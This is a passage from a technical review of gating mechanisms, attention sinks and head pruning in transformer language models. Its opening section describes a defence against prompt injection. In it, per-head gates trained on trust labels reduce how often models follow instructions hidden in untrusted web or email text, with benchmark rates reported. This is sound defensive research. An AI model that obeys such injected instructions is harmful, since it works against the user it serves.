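A gate can also protect a whole source of text. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, gave each token one of three labels. Trusted tokens come from the developer, the user or the model itself. Untrusted tokens come from outside, for example from a web page. Template tokens are formatting markers, including the first token, which usually acts as a sink. Each head has a gate for every combination of the query's label $c_t$ and the key's label $c_s$, and its logit becomes

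$$\ell_{ts} + \log \sigma(g_{c_t c_s})$$

All the gates for trusted text, untrusted text and sinks start at about 0.73. Equal gates cancel in the softmax, so at first the model behaves exactly as it did without them. Shilov and colleagues then froze the model and trained only the gates to favour answers that follow the user's instruction over answers that follow instructions in the untrusted text. GPT-OSS-20B has 18,432 gate parameters.

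No rule favours trusted text, so any advantage it gains comes from training. Labels mark which text is trusted, so the heads do not have to identify it. The gates also do not depend on a token's age, so they treat a trusted token from the start of a long conversation like one from the latest message.

In this design, protecting trusted text is largely the same as suppressing untrusted text. Halving a head's gates from 0.8 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text to 0.4 and 0.05 would not change how it divides attention between the two. Shilov and colleagues therefore measured the difference between the logarithms of the two gates for trusted queries. In both GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.3-70B, most heads shifted attention towards trusted text, but a minority shifted it towards untrusted text.

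To test whether these differences mattered, they replaced the learned gates with a single gate for untrusted text, the same in every head. They tried several gate strengths on GPT-OSS-20B, using a benchmark of tool-use tasks with unwanted instructions in the untrusted text.

| Gates | Factor for untrusted text, relative to trusted | Tasks completed | Unwanted instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
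| Uniform, weak | 0.24 | 60.8% | 11.1% |
| Uniform, medium | 0.09 | 50.8% | 1.5% |
| Uniform, strong | 0.04 | 22.6% | Under 0.4% |
| Learned | Varies | 59.6% | 1.1% |

No uniform gate matched the learned gates on both measures. The medium gate came close on unwanted instructions, but the model completed fewer tasks with it, presumably because many tasks require reading untrusted text. Results were similar on a second benchmark.

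Shilov and colleagues conclude that learning separate gates for each head is important, but their comparison supports a weaker claim. The uniform gate was also untrained, and it was the same in every layer and for every kind of query. A trained gate that varied between layers but not between the heads within a layer might have done just as well. Shuffling the learned gates among the heads of each layer, much as Gu, Yang and colleagues shuffled cache shares, would isolate the differences between heads.

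Another experiment switched on the gates for two groups of heads separately. On a set of emails, the original GPT-OSS-20B flagged hidden instructions 11.0% of the time. This rose to 28.2% with only the gates that shift attention towards untrusted text switched on, and fell to 3.6% with only the gates that shift attention away from it. The direction of a head's shift therefore has a causal effect on the model's behaviour. But with all the gates on, the rate was 3.1%, so the heads that shift attention towards untrusted text did not improve detection in the complete system. They may still help with ordinary reading of that text, which this experiment did not measure.

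### Matching tokens by age, frequency and position

Showing that a head preserves a certain kind of token requires comparing those tokens with others of the same age, frequency and position that are not thought to be protected. Otherwise, a difference in any of these properties can look like a preference for that kind of token.

Age matters because older tokens have had more chances to disappear, and because retention scores fall with time. A head might seem to prefer numbers only because the latest part of a solution contains many of them. Frequency matters because a common token such as "the" can top both lists. Position matters because the first few tokens often act as sinks, and because some kinds of text usually come first. The head in layer 9 of Qwen3-4B that kept the problem statement may have learned to keep problem statements, or to keep whatever comes near the start. Putting an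 unrelated passage of the same length before the problem would help distinguish the two.

A single snapshot of one text cannot separate a token's age from its position, because after 1,000 tokens the token at position 200 is always 800 tokens old. Researchers have to compare texts of different lengths or put different tokens in the same place. For example, they could write pairs of texts that differ only in whether position 200 holds a number or an equally common word, then record how often each head still has that token 800 positions later. A head that specialises in numbers should show a clear difference, while most others should not.

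The comparison closest to a matched test in these studies is between learned gates and a policy that keeps only the most recent tokens. Gu, Yang and colleagues gave each head the same cache size under both methods. On difficult mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B solved 59.2% with the learned gates, 12.1% with the recency policy and 65.4% with the full cache. They also examined records of a model doing software engineering and found 39 facts from the original task descriptions that the model used later. The learned gates kept all 39 in the cache until the model used them, while the recency policy had already deleted the original entries for 37.

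This shows that the gates kept useful old tokens, but not that they chose well among them, because the simple policy had hardly any old tokens to use. Random selection is a better control for that. In the same study, Random Attention always kept the problem's tokens and chose the others at random. On a set of easier mathematics problems with a cache of 1,024 tokens, it solved 86.9%, compared with 82.4% for the learned gates, although its answers were longer. On the harder problems with a cache of 2,048 tokens, the learned gates solved 60.0% and Random Attention solved 38.8%. Good accuracy on the easier set is therefore no evidence that gates select meaningful tokens, but their choices clearly helped on the harder set.

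Both controls test whole caches. A test of a single head would delete the tokens it supposedly protects, such as periods, from that head's cache only, then restore them and delete the same number of other tokens matched for age, frequency and position. If deleting the periods hurt predictions much more, the model would depend on that head to keep periods. If both deletions did equal harm, the head would need old tokens, but not periods in particular.

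## Output gates, attention sinks and heads that do nothing

A head that puts half of its attention on the first token may only be using it as a sink, not keeping that token available. Softmax weights must sum to one, so the head has to put its attention somewhere even when its output isn't needed. Output gates help test this explanation because they can shut off a head's output without a sink. If heads use sinks for that purpose, sinks should be rarer in models with output gates.

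### How a sink acts as a gate

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* shows the connection by separating the sink from the other tokens. If the sink's value is zero, the head's weighted average is

$$\sum_{s} a_{ts} v_s = (1 - a_{t,\text{sink}}) \sum_{s \neq \text{sink}} \tilde{a}_{ts} v_s$$

where $\tilde{a}_{ts}$ are the weights that the other tokens would have if the sink were absent. The factor $1 - a_{t,\text{sink}}$ lies between 0 and 1 and scales everything the head adds, just as an output gate does. In the worked example with a sink, the middle and newest tokens would have weights of 0.73 and 0.27 without it, for an average value of 1.27. The sink takes 67% of the attention, so the implicit gate is 0.33 and the output is 0.42.

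The implicit gate even has the same mathematical form as a learned one:

$$1 - a_{t,\text{sink}} = \sigma\left(\log \sum_{s \neq \text{sink}} e^{\ell_{ts}} - \ell_{t,\text{sink}}\right)$$

The gate closes when the sink's logit is high compared with the others. Since the logits depend on the current query, the gate can be almost open at one token and almost closed at the next.

Some models have a purpose-built sink. In GPT-OSS, each head has a learned number that adds an extra term to the softmax denominator, so part of the attention goes to no token. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is exactly equivalent to an ordinary softmax followed by a sigmoid gate. With a first-token sink, the equivalence is only approximate because the token's value is small but not zero. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* found first-token values near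 zero in several ordinary models. Setting them to exactly zero barely affected performance, which suggests that the heads were not preserving the first token's content.

### Where a gate removes the sink

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared gates at five places in the attention layer. Their main models have 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active per token, and they trained each model on 400 billion tokens.

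| Position of the gate | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No gate | 6.026 |
| On the queries | 5.981 |
| On the keys | 6.016 |
| On the values | 5.820 |
| On each head's output, before the output matrix | 5.761 |
| After the output matrix | 6.017 |

The two best positions lie between the value matrix and the output matrix. Without a gate, these matrices act as a single linear step. A gate that depends on the text makes the step non-linear, which lets the model compute more.

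Qiu and colleagues then varied the gate and measured the average share of attention on the first token.

| Gate | Mean gate | Attention on first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Separate gate for every entry of each head's output | 0.116 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One gate per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Same gates for all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| On the values | 0.221 | 29.7% | 5.820 |
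| Constant, whatever the text | 0.335 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Restricted to between 0.5 and 1 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

Gates specific to each head nearly eliminated the attention sink. Sharing gates across heads was much less effective, presumably because different heads need to be silenced at different tokens. Qiu and colleagues write that the shared gates do not reduce attention to the first token, but in their reported figures it falls by about a third. A gate restricted so that it could at most halve a head's output left the sink almost intact.

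Removing the sink does not explain most of the improvement in prediction. Shared gates and one gate per head gave nearly the same perplexity, although first-token attention was four times higher with shared gates. A sink can also take 46.7% of the attention without a comparable loss in long-context performance. At 32,000 tokens, a length these models had trained on, the benchmark score was 79.5 without gates and 79.8 with them. The gated model did much better only after Qiu and colleagues extended the context to 128,000 tokens by changing the position encoding, scoring 58.8 against 31.7. They suggest that sinks adapt poorly to such a change.

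The constant gate multiplies by a constant, which is a linear operation that the output matrix could absorb, so the gate cannot let the model compute anything new. Qiu and colleagues suggest that it helped by adding non-linearity, but its benefit must come from a change in how training proceeds or from chance differences between runs.

The gated heads learned to produce much larger outputs than the heads in the model without gates, and the gates scaled these outputs back to an ordinary size. The average size of the heads' output entries was 0.71 before the gate and 0.05 after it, and it was also close to 0.05 in the model without gates. Because of this scale ambiguity, seen here in a real language model, the low mean gate of 0.116 is not evidence that the heads are idle.

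However, the gates evidently suppressed some outputs much more than others. When Qiu and colleagues multiplied the outputs by the average gate instead of the actual gates, fewer entries ended up near zero.

### Gates that depend on the current input

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, tested what a gate must depend on to replace a sink. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the design at a time. Their percentages are shares of heads that have a sink, so they are not directly comparable with the shares of attention above.

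| What the gate depends on | Heads with a sink | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Current internal vector, one gate per head | 6.4% | 10.1 |
| Current internal vector, one gate for all heads | 31.2% | 10.2 |
| Nothing (constant), one gate per head | 41.3% | 10.1 |
| Position only | 41.1% | 10.1 |
| Current token's identity only | 31.1% | 10.0 |

A constant gate scales a head's output by the same factor at every token, so it cannot suppress the head at one token and let it contribute at the next. An attention sink can, because its weight changes with the query. Sinks mostly disappeared only when each head had a gate that could also vary from token to token. Sun and colleagues infer that sinks had been serving as input-dependent gates and are unnecessary once the model has explicit ones.

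The experiment supports this inference well for sinks in general, but it does not show that every head with a sink was using it as a gate. A few heads kept their sinks even with the best gates. The last row shows that the token's identity alone can replace part of the sink's function. For example, some heads may be unnecessary after most commas, regardless of the rest of the text.

Sun and colleagues also found that heads with sinks otherwise attend mostly to nearby tokens. They suggest that sinks help heads ignore distant text when it is not useful. If so, a head that puts most of its attention on the oldest token may be a local head.

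As further evidence, they trained a model with a context of 4,096 tokens but left the first 1,024 positions out of the loss, so that it never had to learn to predict from short contexts. The share of heads with a sink fell from 46.0% to 13.0%, and perplexity did not change. But some of the sinks may have moved to other early tokens. The largest internal values, which usually occur at sink tokens, rose about tenfold in the same model, so some tokens probably still had a special status.

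In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026), the training task had a similarly large effect. The models had about a million parameters and learned to look up a value in a sequence of partly random symbols. Models trained to predict every symbol put 31.6% of their attention on the first token, compared with 4.9% for models trained to produce only the final answer, and accuracy was about the same. This fits the idea that sinks form when heads must produce an output at many positions where there is nothing useful to read.

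Adding output gates to these small models lowered the sink's share only to 26.1%. That drop is much smaller than the variation between seeds, since the three models without gates had shares of 8.9%, 40.5% and 45.5%. The gates' mean value was 0.686, and Rizwan and colleagues conclude that the gates had not learned to close. Qiu and colleagues' restricted gate supports this, because it had a similar mean and also left the sink in place.

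### Sinks that carry information

Some sinks do contribute to a head's output. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) studies vision transformers, which process image patches instead of words and let every patch attend to every other. The paper distinguishes sinks that let a head do nothing from sinks that broadcast, where many positions copy the same information from one token. Both kinds produce the same bright column in an attention map.

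The length of the value vector at the sink distinguishes heads that do nothing from heads that add nearly the same vector at every position. If a head puts nearly all of its attention on one token and still outputs almost nothing, that token's value vector must be almost zero. In DINOv2-G, a large vision model, Fesser and colleagues found one group of sinks, mostly in the early and middle layers, whose value vectors were less than a fifth of the normal length. Another group, in deeper layers, had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector at every position.

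Interventions confirmed the difference. Setting the value of a do-nothing sink to zero had little effect, but removing a broadcasting sink's contribution changed the model's final vectors. Blocking attention to a do-nothing sink was also disruptive, because the attention then had to go to tokens with real content. Oskin's test on Mistral-7B is consistent with this, since moving sink attention to recent tokens hurt the model more than silencing the heads did.

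Adding output gates eliminated the do-nothing sinks that Fesser and colleagues could detect, but broadcasting sinks became more common. Gates therefore replace the sink's do-nothing function but not its broadcasting function.

In a language model, the first token cannot attend to later tokens, so it cannot carry information about them, whereas a period or line break can carry information about the words before it. A large attention weight on the first token is therefore weak evidence that a head preserves useful content. A large weight on a period is more ambiguous, and interpreting it requires at least checking the size of the period's value vector.

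### Estimating how active a head is

If a sink acts as a gate, the attention on it indicates how active the head is. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* scores each head by its average gate value over a sample of tokens, using the learned gate in models with output gates and 1 minus the attention on the sink in other models. In Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-Next-80B, some heads scored high and many scored very low. In a 2-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained, mostly the same heads scored high on every dataset. Because the score only measures how far the gate is open, it doesn't show how much the head adds.

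The paper also warns that several sinks and gates can act on one head at once. Punctuation can attract surplus attention too, although it often carries information from earlier words. DeepSeek-V4 has a learned sink like the one in GPT-OSS, but its first token still receives substantial attention. Even a model with explicit output gates can develop sinks. For a set $\mathcal{S}$ of tokens and learned sinks that absorb attention without adding content, the implicit gate becomes

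$$1 - \sum_{j \in \mathcal{S}} a_{tj}$$

and any explicit gate multiplies it. For example, a head might have an output gate of 0.5 and put 80% of its attention on a sink with a value of zero. Only 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1, of its remaining signal gets through. Another head with a gate of 0.2 and no sink lets through twice as much, but looks less active if one compares only the output gates. The paper suggests finding hidden sinks by looking for tokens with high attention and small values, but leaves a full account of how the gates interact to future work.

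Measuring the size of a head's output avoids having to list every sink. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared 12 scores for inactivity in 14 models. They zeroed the heads each score identified and measured accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The average size of a head's output, relative to other heads in its layer, was the best score for eight models and among the top three for 13. First-token attention alone missed more than 7% of inactive heads on average, partly because a head can also produce almost no output by spreading its attention over several tokens with small value vectors.

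Even output size is an imperfect measure. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues computed it before applying the output matrix, which can still enlarge or shrink what the head adds to the residual stream.

### Heads fixed on the first token in BLOOM

In *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, Schallon (2026) argues that heads with strong sinks are damaged and can be repaired. In four BLOOM models, which use ALiBi's fixed distance penalties, 31% to 44% of heads put more than half of their attention on the first token. Most of these were high-numbered heads, such as heads 9 to 15 in layers with heads numbered 0 to 15.

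Schallon attributes the pattern to steep distance penalties in the high-numbered heads. But the study's own formula gives those heads the gentlest penalties:

$$m_h = 2^{-8(h+1)/H}$$

Here $h$ is the head's index and $H$ is the number of heads in the layer. The slopes for $H = 16$ are as follows.

| Head | Slope | Penalty on a key 100 tokens back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7071 | 70.7 |
| 4 | 0.1768 | 17.7 |
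| 8 | 0.0442 | 4.4 |
| 12 | 0.0110 | 1.1 |
| 15 | 0.0039 | 0.4 |

Schallon also treats the first token as having no penalty, but under ALiBi it has the largest penalty of any key because it is farthest from the query.

The opposite explanation fits better. For the first token to match the current token's weight at a distance of 100, its content score would have to be about 71 higher in head 0 but only 0.4 higher in head 15. The high-numbered heads can therefore use the first token as a sink easily, while the low-numbered heads hardly can. The affected range also begins at a slope between 0.02 and 0.03 in all four models, whether they have 16 or 32 heads per layer. The one exception is the last of the 32 heads, which has the gentlest slope but lies outside the range that Schallon reports. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, for example by training a model with the slopes in a different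 order.

If the explanation is right, Schallon's label "healthy" is also misleading for the low-numbered heads. The penalty keeps them from attending to the first token, so they would score low on first-token attention even if they contributed nothing.

To repair the affected heads, Schallon reset their query, key and value weights to random numbers, set their output weights to zero, and trained only those heads. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the number of healthy heads rose from 242 to 379 out of 384. Perplexity on the training text fell from 16.99 to 15.10, but on 12 separate prompts it rose from 21.45 to 28.76.

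Schallon attributes the rise to a difference in subject matter. In a second experiment, Schallon trained the heads on ordinary web text. Perplexity on other web text fell from 32.42 to 29.30, but on the 12 prompts it rose again, to 29.59. Further training on web text might have produced the improvement even without repairing the heads. Resetting 14 healthy heads along with the affected ones lowered perplexity on the training text even more, at least briefly, which also suggests that the gains did not come specifically from repair.

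Schallon claims more broadly that these heads are dormant rather than redundant. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* treats heads with strong sinks as redundant, especially in deeper layers, because removing them does little harm. The two views are compatible, since a head that contributes little to a finished model may still be able to learn something useful with different training. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* provides better evidence that this is possible. It reports results for models of three sizes, each trained with three types of attention. In all nine cases, a penalty on uneven activity between heads improved the average benchmark score, by 0.15 to 1.40 points. The penalty may have helped for some other reason, though, and neither experiment shows what the heads were doing before.

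### What a low output gate means

A low output gate at a token means the head adds less there than it would with the gate open, although it may still add a lot. Even a head that adds nothing at a token may be working as it should. A head that copies names, for example, should add nothing when the next word is not a name. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues describe an earlier study of Llama-2-7B in which the effect of removing a head depended on whether the text came from Wikipedia or from GitHub, a site for computer code. Someone who tested such a head on only one kind of text could wrongly conclude that it was useless.

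A low average gate is even harder to interpret. A head that is active only occasionally, with a gate of 1 at every twentieth token and 0 at the others, has an average gate of 0.05. So does a head whose gate is always 0.05, but if its output matrix is twenty times larger than an ordinary head's, it contributes as much as an ordinary head with no gate. A head that contributes almost nothing can have the same average, so we can't tell these heads apart from the average alone.

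Counts of inactive heads need the same caution. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could set more than 12% of heads to zero, on average, while keeping MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original. But they chose the heads separately for each input, so a head they removed for one question could be active for the next. The result shows that many heads are unnecessary for any given input, but it doesn't show that a model could permanently lose 12% of its heads.

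## Gates fitted after training, and tests by ablation

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) tested whether they could permanently remove heads from translation models. They attached a gate to each head of a trained model, then trained the model further with a penalty on open gates. They had already assigned roles to heads from attention maps, so they could also see which roles the remaining heads had.

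### Pruning a translation model

The models translated from English. The encoder, which reads the English sentence, had six layers of eight heads. Each positional head gave its highest weight to the same neighbor of the current token, either the one before or the one after, at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads linked words by grammar, such as a verb and its object. An object often comes at a predictable distance from its verb, so a head counted as syntactic only if it was at least 10% more accurate than always guessing the most common distance. In an English–Russian model, the best head for linking a verb to its object was right 78% of the time, compared with 41% for guessing. The best head for linking a noun to its adjective was right 74% of the time, compared with 72% for guessing, which is weak evidence that it tracks grammar. One head in the first layer pointed to the rarest words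 in the sentence.

Each gate multiplied one head's output and had the same value for every sentence. Voita and colleagues wanted to penalise the number of gates above zero, but that number changes in jumps, which gradient-based training cannot handle. They therefore made each gate random during training, with some probability of being exactly 0, and penalised the probability that it was not:

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_i \left(1 - P(g_i = 0)\right)$$

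Enlarging a head's output weights does not avoid this penalty, because a gate of exactly 0 blocks the output however large those weights are. By the end, nearly every gate was either almost certainly 0 or almost certainly 1, which left an ordinary transformer with fewer heads.

Removing most of the encoder heads barely lowered translation quality, as measured by BLEU, which scores overlap with reference translations from 0 to 100. On a standard English–Russian dataset, a model with 10 of its 48 encoder heads scored within 0.15 points of the full model. On film subtitles, which have shorter sentences, keeping only 4 heads lowered the score by 0.25 points. With 17 heads left, the subtitle model still had heads for every role that the attention maps had suggested. Voita and colleagues conclude that specialised heads are the last to be pruned.

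The agreement between gates and maps is weaker evidence than it looks, because the encoder's other weights kept training while the gates closed, so a surviving head may not have had the same role in the original model. As heads disappeared, for example, positional heads also began to track grammar. The experiment is good evidence that these patterns help translation, but not that the model needed the particular heads that showed them at the start. Functions can also shift between types of layer. In *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) froze the recurrent layers of small hybrid models during training, and the attention layers quickly took on more of the retrieval.

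Heads that can be removed from a trained model may still have helped it learn. Voita and colleagues pruned one model from 144 heads to 26 across the encoder and decoder, and BLEU fell from 29.6 to 28.90. A new model trained from scratch with 26 heads in the same layers reached only 28.41.

### Gates on how far a head can see

In DuoAttention, Xiao and colleagues trained only the gates and froze the rest of the model, so no other part could learn to compensate. A closed gate limits a head to the first 128 tokens and the latest 256 instead of switching it off, so the gate measures how much the model depends on that head's access to the text in between.

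They fitted the gates on an artificial task. They hid ten random passkeys of 32 words each in a long text and had the model repeat them at the end. If $H$ stands for the model's final internal vectors at the passkey tokens, the loss is roughly

$$L = \left\| H_{\text{full}} - H_{\text{mixed}} \right\|^2 + 0.05 \sum_i |\alpha_i|$$

Fitting the gates on ordinary text selected worse heads. Most words in ordinary text are predictable from nearby words, so the loss provides little information about which heads need distant text.

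A simplified case shows what a gate's final value means. Suppose the other gates stay fixed, fully closing one gate would add $D$ to the first term, and partly closing it would add an amount proportional to the square of how far it closes. Training then minimises $D(1-\alpha)^2 + 0.05\alpha$, which gives $\alpha = 1 - 0.025/D$, or 0 if $D$ is below 0.025.

| Error from closing the gate ($D$) | Final gate |
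|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 2.5 | 0.99 |

The last two heads differ tenfold in importance, but their gates differ by only 0.09. Doubling the penalty would close the second gate completely. Fitted gates therefore separate heads well when their importance is close to the penalty for staying open, but rank them poorly when it is well above that penalty.

After fitting, Xiao and colleagues gave full attention to the heads with the highest gates and restricted the rest. They kept 25% in Llama-2-7B and 50% in Llama-3-8B. They chose these shares themselves by setting a threshold, so the figures do not count how many retrieval heads the models naturally have. What they tested is whether performance holds up at those shares. These are average scores on LongBench, a set of 21 tasks with long texts:

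| | Llama-2-7B, 25% kept | Llama-3-8B, 50% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 37.52 | 40.08 |
| Heads selected by gates | 34.49 | 40.21 |
| Best method that drops tokens from every head | 29.78 | 35.76 |

Leaving half of the heads unrestricted was enough for Llama-3-8B. Llama-2-7B lost three points with a quarter unrestricted, so some of its restricted heads had probably been using distant text.

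Xiao and colleagues also compared gates with attention maps as ways of selecting heads, using the same passkey data for both. In Mistral-7B, selecting heads by gates preserved passkey retrieval much better, but they show this result only as a graph. They give numbers for a comparison with FastGen, which uses each head's attention map to decide which tokens that head can drop. On 16 LongBench tasks with Llama-3-8B, DuoAttention averaged 40.01 and FastGen 32.82, though FastGen had at least as much memory. The two methods also differ in what they drop, so the gap can't be attributed to choosing heads with gates alone.

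### One gate for several heads

In Llama-2-7B every head has its own keys and values. In Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B each group of four heads shares one set, and DuoAttention has a single gate for the group. If one head relies on distant text, the gate has to stay open, so the other three look global too.

Grouping can make the number of global heads look much larger than it is. If 16% of heads depended on distant text and were scattered at random, about half of all groups of four would contain at least one, since $1 - 0.84^4 = 0.50$. The larger share kept in Llama-3-8B could therefore come partly from grouping, although the two models also differ in their training.

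In *HeadMem*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a real example of this scattering. They looked for heads in Llama-3.1-8B that attend from a question to its answer in a long text, and selected 16 of the 1,024. These belong to 14 groups, so keeping those groups global would keep 56 heads global, 40 of them unselected.

Researchers also cannot tell from a shared gate whether one head in the group is essential or all four help a little. They can separate these cases by restricting each head's attention individually. This saves no memory, but the experiment is easy to run because each head computes its own attention weights even when it shares its keys and values.

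### Labels from the weights alone

*Autonomy-of-Heads* labels heads without fitting gates or running any text through the model. A head's logits depend on its query and key matrices only through their product:

$$M_h = W_K^{\top} W_Q$$

This product pairs directions in the current token's vector with directions in earlier tokens' vectors. Each pair has a strength $\sigma_k$, known as a singular value. The paper measures how many pairs matter with the effective rank:

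$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\right), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Three equal strengths give an effective rank of 3, while strengths of 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.9. The method labels heads with a low effective rank as retrieval heads, on the theory that a few dominant directions let a head search the whole context for specific content. Kim's rescaling of query and key weights would not change the label because it leaves $M_h$ unchanged.

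The LongBench averages below come from models that kept full attention in half of their key-value groups, except in the first row.

| How the groups were selected | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention everywhere | 39.10 | 48.65 | 37.94 |
| Lowest effective rank | 38.78 | 47.55 | 34.95 |
| DuoAttention's fitted gates | 36.68 | 45.81 | 27.54 |
| Random | 29.53 | 30.89 | 25.57 |
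| Highest effective rank | 21.45 | 23.31 | 23.52 |

The last row is a control. If effective rank were unrelated to a head's role, reversing the order would do no worse than choosing at random.

The paper compares only these scores and does not measure how often its labels agree with the fitted gates on individual heads. Both methods clearly beat random selection in two of the models, so their choices there probably overlap. But each method selects half of the groups, which is enough that two quite different selections could both include the few heads that matter most. In Qwen2.5-7B, the fitted gates scored only two points above random selection, so the two methods' choices could differ even more there.

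It is also unclear why effective rank works. Stable rank, a similar measure that gives more weight to the strongest direction, averaged only 32.46 on Llama-3.1-8B, barely above random selection, so a few dominant directions cannot fully explain it. The label also does not depend on a head's values or output matrix, so it cannot show that the model uses what the head copies. The evidence for that is that retrieval collapses when the heads are restricted.

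Heads that share keys and values need a single label in this method too. On Llama-3.1-8B, scoring each group by its average effective rank gave 47.55, and using the lowest rank gave 47.60. Using the highest gave 45.82, because one local-looking head could then get the whole group labelled local even if it contained a retrieval head.

### Sorting heads with two fits

DuoAttention's gates concern only distance. In Causal Head Gating, Nam and colleagues scaled each head's entire output, again with the rest of the model frozen. They fitted the gates $G$ to a particular task by minimising

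$$L = -\sum \log P(y \mid x, G) - \lambda \sum_i \sigma^{-1}(G_i)$$

The first term falls as the model gives more probability to the correct text $y$ after the prompt $x$. The inverse sigmoid, $\sigma^{-1}$, rises with the gate, so a positive $\lambda$ pushes gates towards 1 and a negative $\lambda$ towards 0. Its value is capped to keep this push weak.

They first fitted the gates with $\lambda = 0$ and used the result as the starting point for two further fits. A positive $\lambda$ gives $G^+$, and a negative one gives $G^-$. Besides needed and irrelevant heads, some heads make the model worse at the task, and their gates fall even when the penalty pushes them towards 1.

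Nam and colleagues turn the two gates into three scores: $G^-$ for facilitation, $1 - G^+$ for interference and $G^+ \times (1 - G^-)$ for irrelevance. Here are three invented heads:

| | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Facilitation | Interference | Irrelevance | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.05 | Facilitating |
| Head B | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.05 | Interfering |
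| Head C | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.93 | Irrelevant |

With only the first fit, head C would look as important as head A. The irrelevance formula used here comes from the paper's summary table. The main text swaps the two gates in the formula, which would give head C a score of about 0.001.

They fitted gates for four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on grammar, commonsense and mathematics questions. Facilitation scores were at least 0.5 for 25.6% of heads on grammar, 27.4% on commonsense and 52.6% on mathematics.

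To check the labels, the researchers started from the gates in $G^+$ and compared the model's predictions with a head fully on and fully off, adding heads in order of score. Ablating facilitating heads made the correct text less likely, and ablating irrelevant heads changed little. Ablating interfering heads made the correct text more likely until no more such heads remained. This confirms that the scores predict the effect of an intervention. But $G^+$ had already turned down the interfering heads, so the check does not show that removing these heads from the untouched model would have the same effects.

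### The same model, fitted again

Nam and colleagues repeated each fit with ten seeds on the same language model, so any differences came from the fitting. Across all tasks, 84% of heads scored at least 0.5 for facilitation or interference with at least one seed, but few did so with all ten. The ranges below are across the four models.

| Task | Facilitating with at least one seed | Facilitating with all ten |
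|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 68–73% | 0.7–1.5% |
| Commonsense | 57–75% | 3.0–18.7% |
| Mathematics | 74–81% | 18.3–38.3% |

Interference was even less stable across seeds. In any model or task, no more than 1.3% of heads interfered under all ten seeds, while between 14% and 59% interfered under at least one.

These results are still far from random. If each of the ten fits had picked a quarter of the heads by chance, about 94% of heads would have been picked at least once, and about one in a million every time. The few heads that facilitate in every fit are therefore good candidates for a stable role, but a single fit is not enough to identify them.

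Redundancy could produce this instability. If two heads supply the same information and the task needs only one of them, fitting that pushes the gates towards 0 can close either gate as long as the other stays open, and small random differences decide which one closes. The head whose gate stays open is then classed as facilitating and the other as irrelevant, and another seed may reverse them. Nam and colleagues interpret their results this way, and conclude that the models contain several overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task.

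They also report that scores are very similar across models. The 54 correlations, one for each pair of models on each task and score, have an average of 0.992 and a minimum of 0.949. These figures support the claim that the models have similar proportions of heads at each score, but not that corresponding heads play the same roles in different models. The models have different numbers of heads, and the paper does not explain how it paired them. If it compared sorted lists of scores, the correlations would be high almost automatically, because both lists rise together.

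One way to deal with unstable fits is to require several of them to agree. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, studied models' tendency to repeat sentences from the prompt. For example, after reading "Paris is part of France", a model becomes more likely to give that sentence as its answer to a question about Tokyo. For each of 16 kinds of fact, they fitted on-off gates that reduced this tendency while switching off as few heads as possible. They then selected the heads that at least 8 of the 16 fits had switched off. Turning off these heads, 2% to 4% of the total, reduced the repetition without hurting the models' performance. Agreement across kinds of fact also makes it less likely that the heads matter only for one kind of question.

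### From importance to function

To narrow down what facilitating heads do, Nam and colleagues fitted a single set of gates to preserve one ability and destroy another. They used six simple word tasks, such as giving a country's capital or a noun's plural. One version of each prompt gave ten examples, from which the model had to infer the task. The other described the task and gave one example. They fitted the gates on five tasks and tested them on the sixth.

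In the test on plurals, gates meant to destroy learning from examples but preserve instruction following cut accuracy from 98% to 0% on prompts with ten examples, and from 98% to 21% on prompts with instructions. Gates meant to do the reverse cut accuracy from 98% to 92% with examples and to 0% with instructions. Across the six tasks, instruction following held up well in three when the gates were meant to preserve it, and learning from examples held up well in four.

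This is better evidence of function than a facilitation score because the gates carried over to a task they were not fitted on, and they impaired performance much more when the task was presented one way than the other. The plural test also shows that the separation is incomplete. Because the gates change many heads at once, the result is evidence about what groups of heads do, not what any single head does.

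Nam and colleagues also compared their scores with those from another causal method. They gave a model prompts with wrongly paired examples, then replaced one head's output with that head's output from a correctly paired prompt. Heads whose replaced output restored the right answer had significantly higher facilitation scores than other heads. The comparison used each head's highest score from 10 or 20 fits, which tends to make scores look high because most heads facilitate in at least one fit. But this applied equally to both groups, so the difference still supports the method.

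### How ablation can mislead

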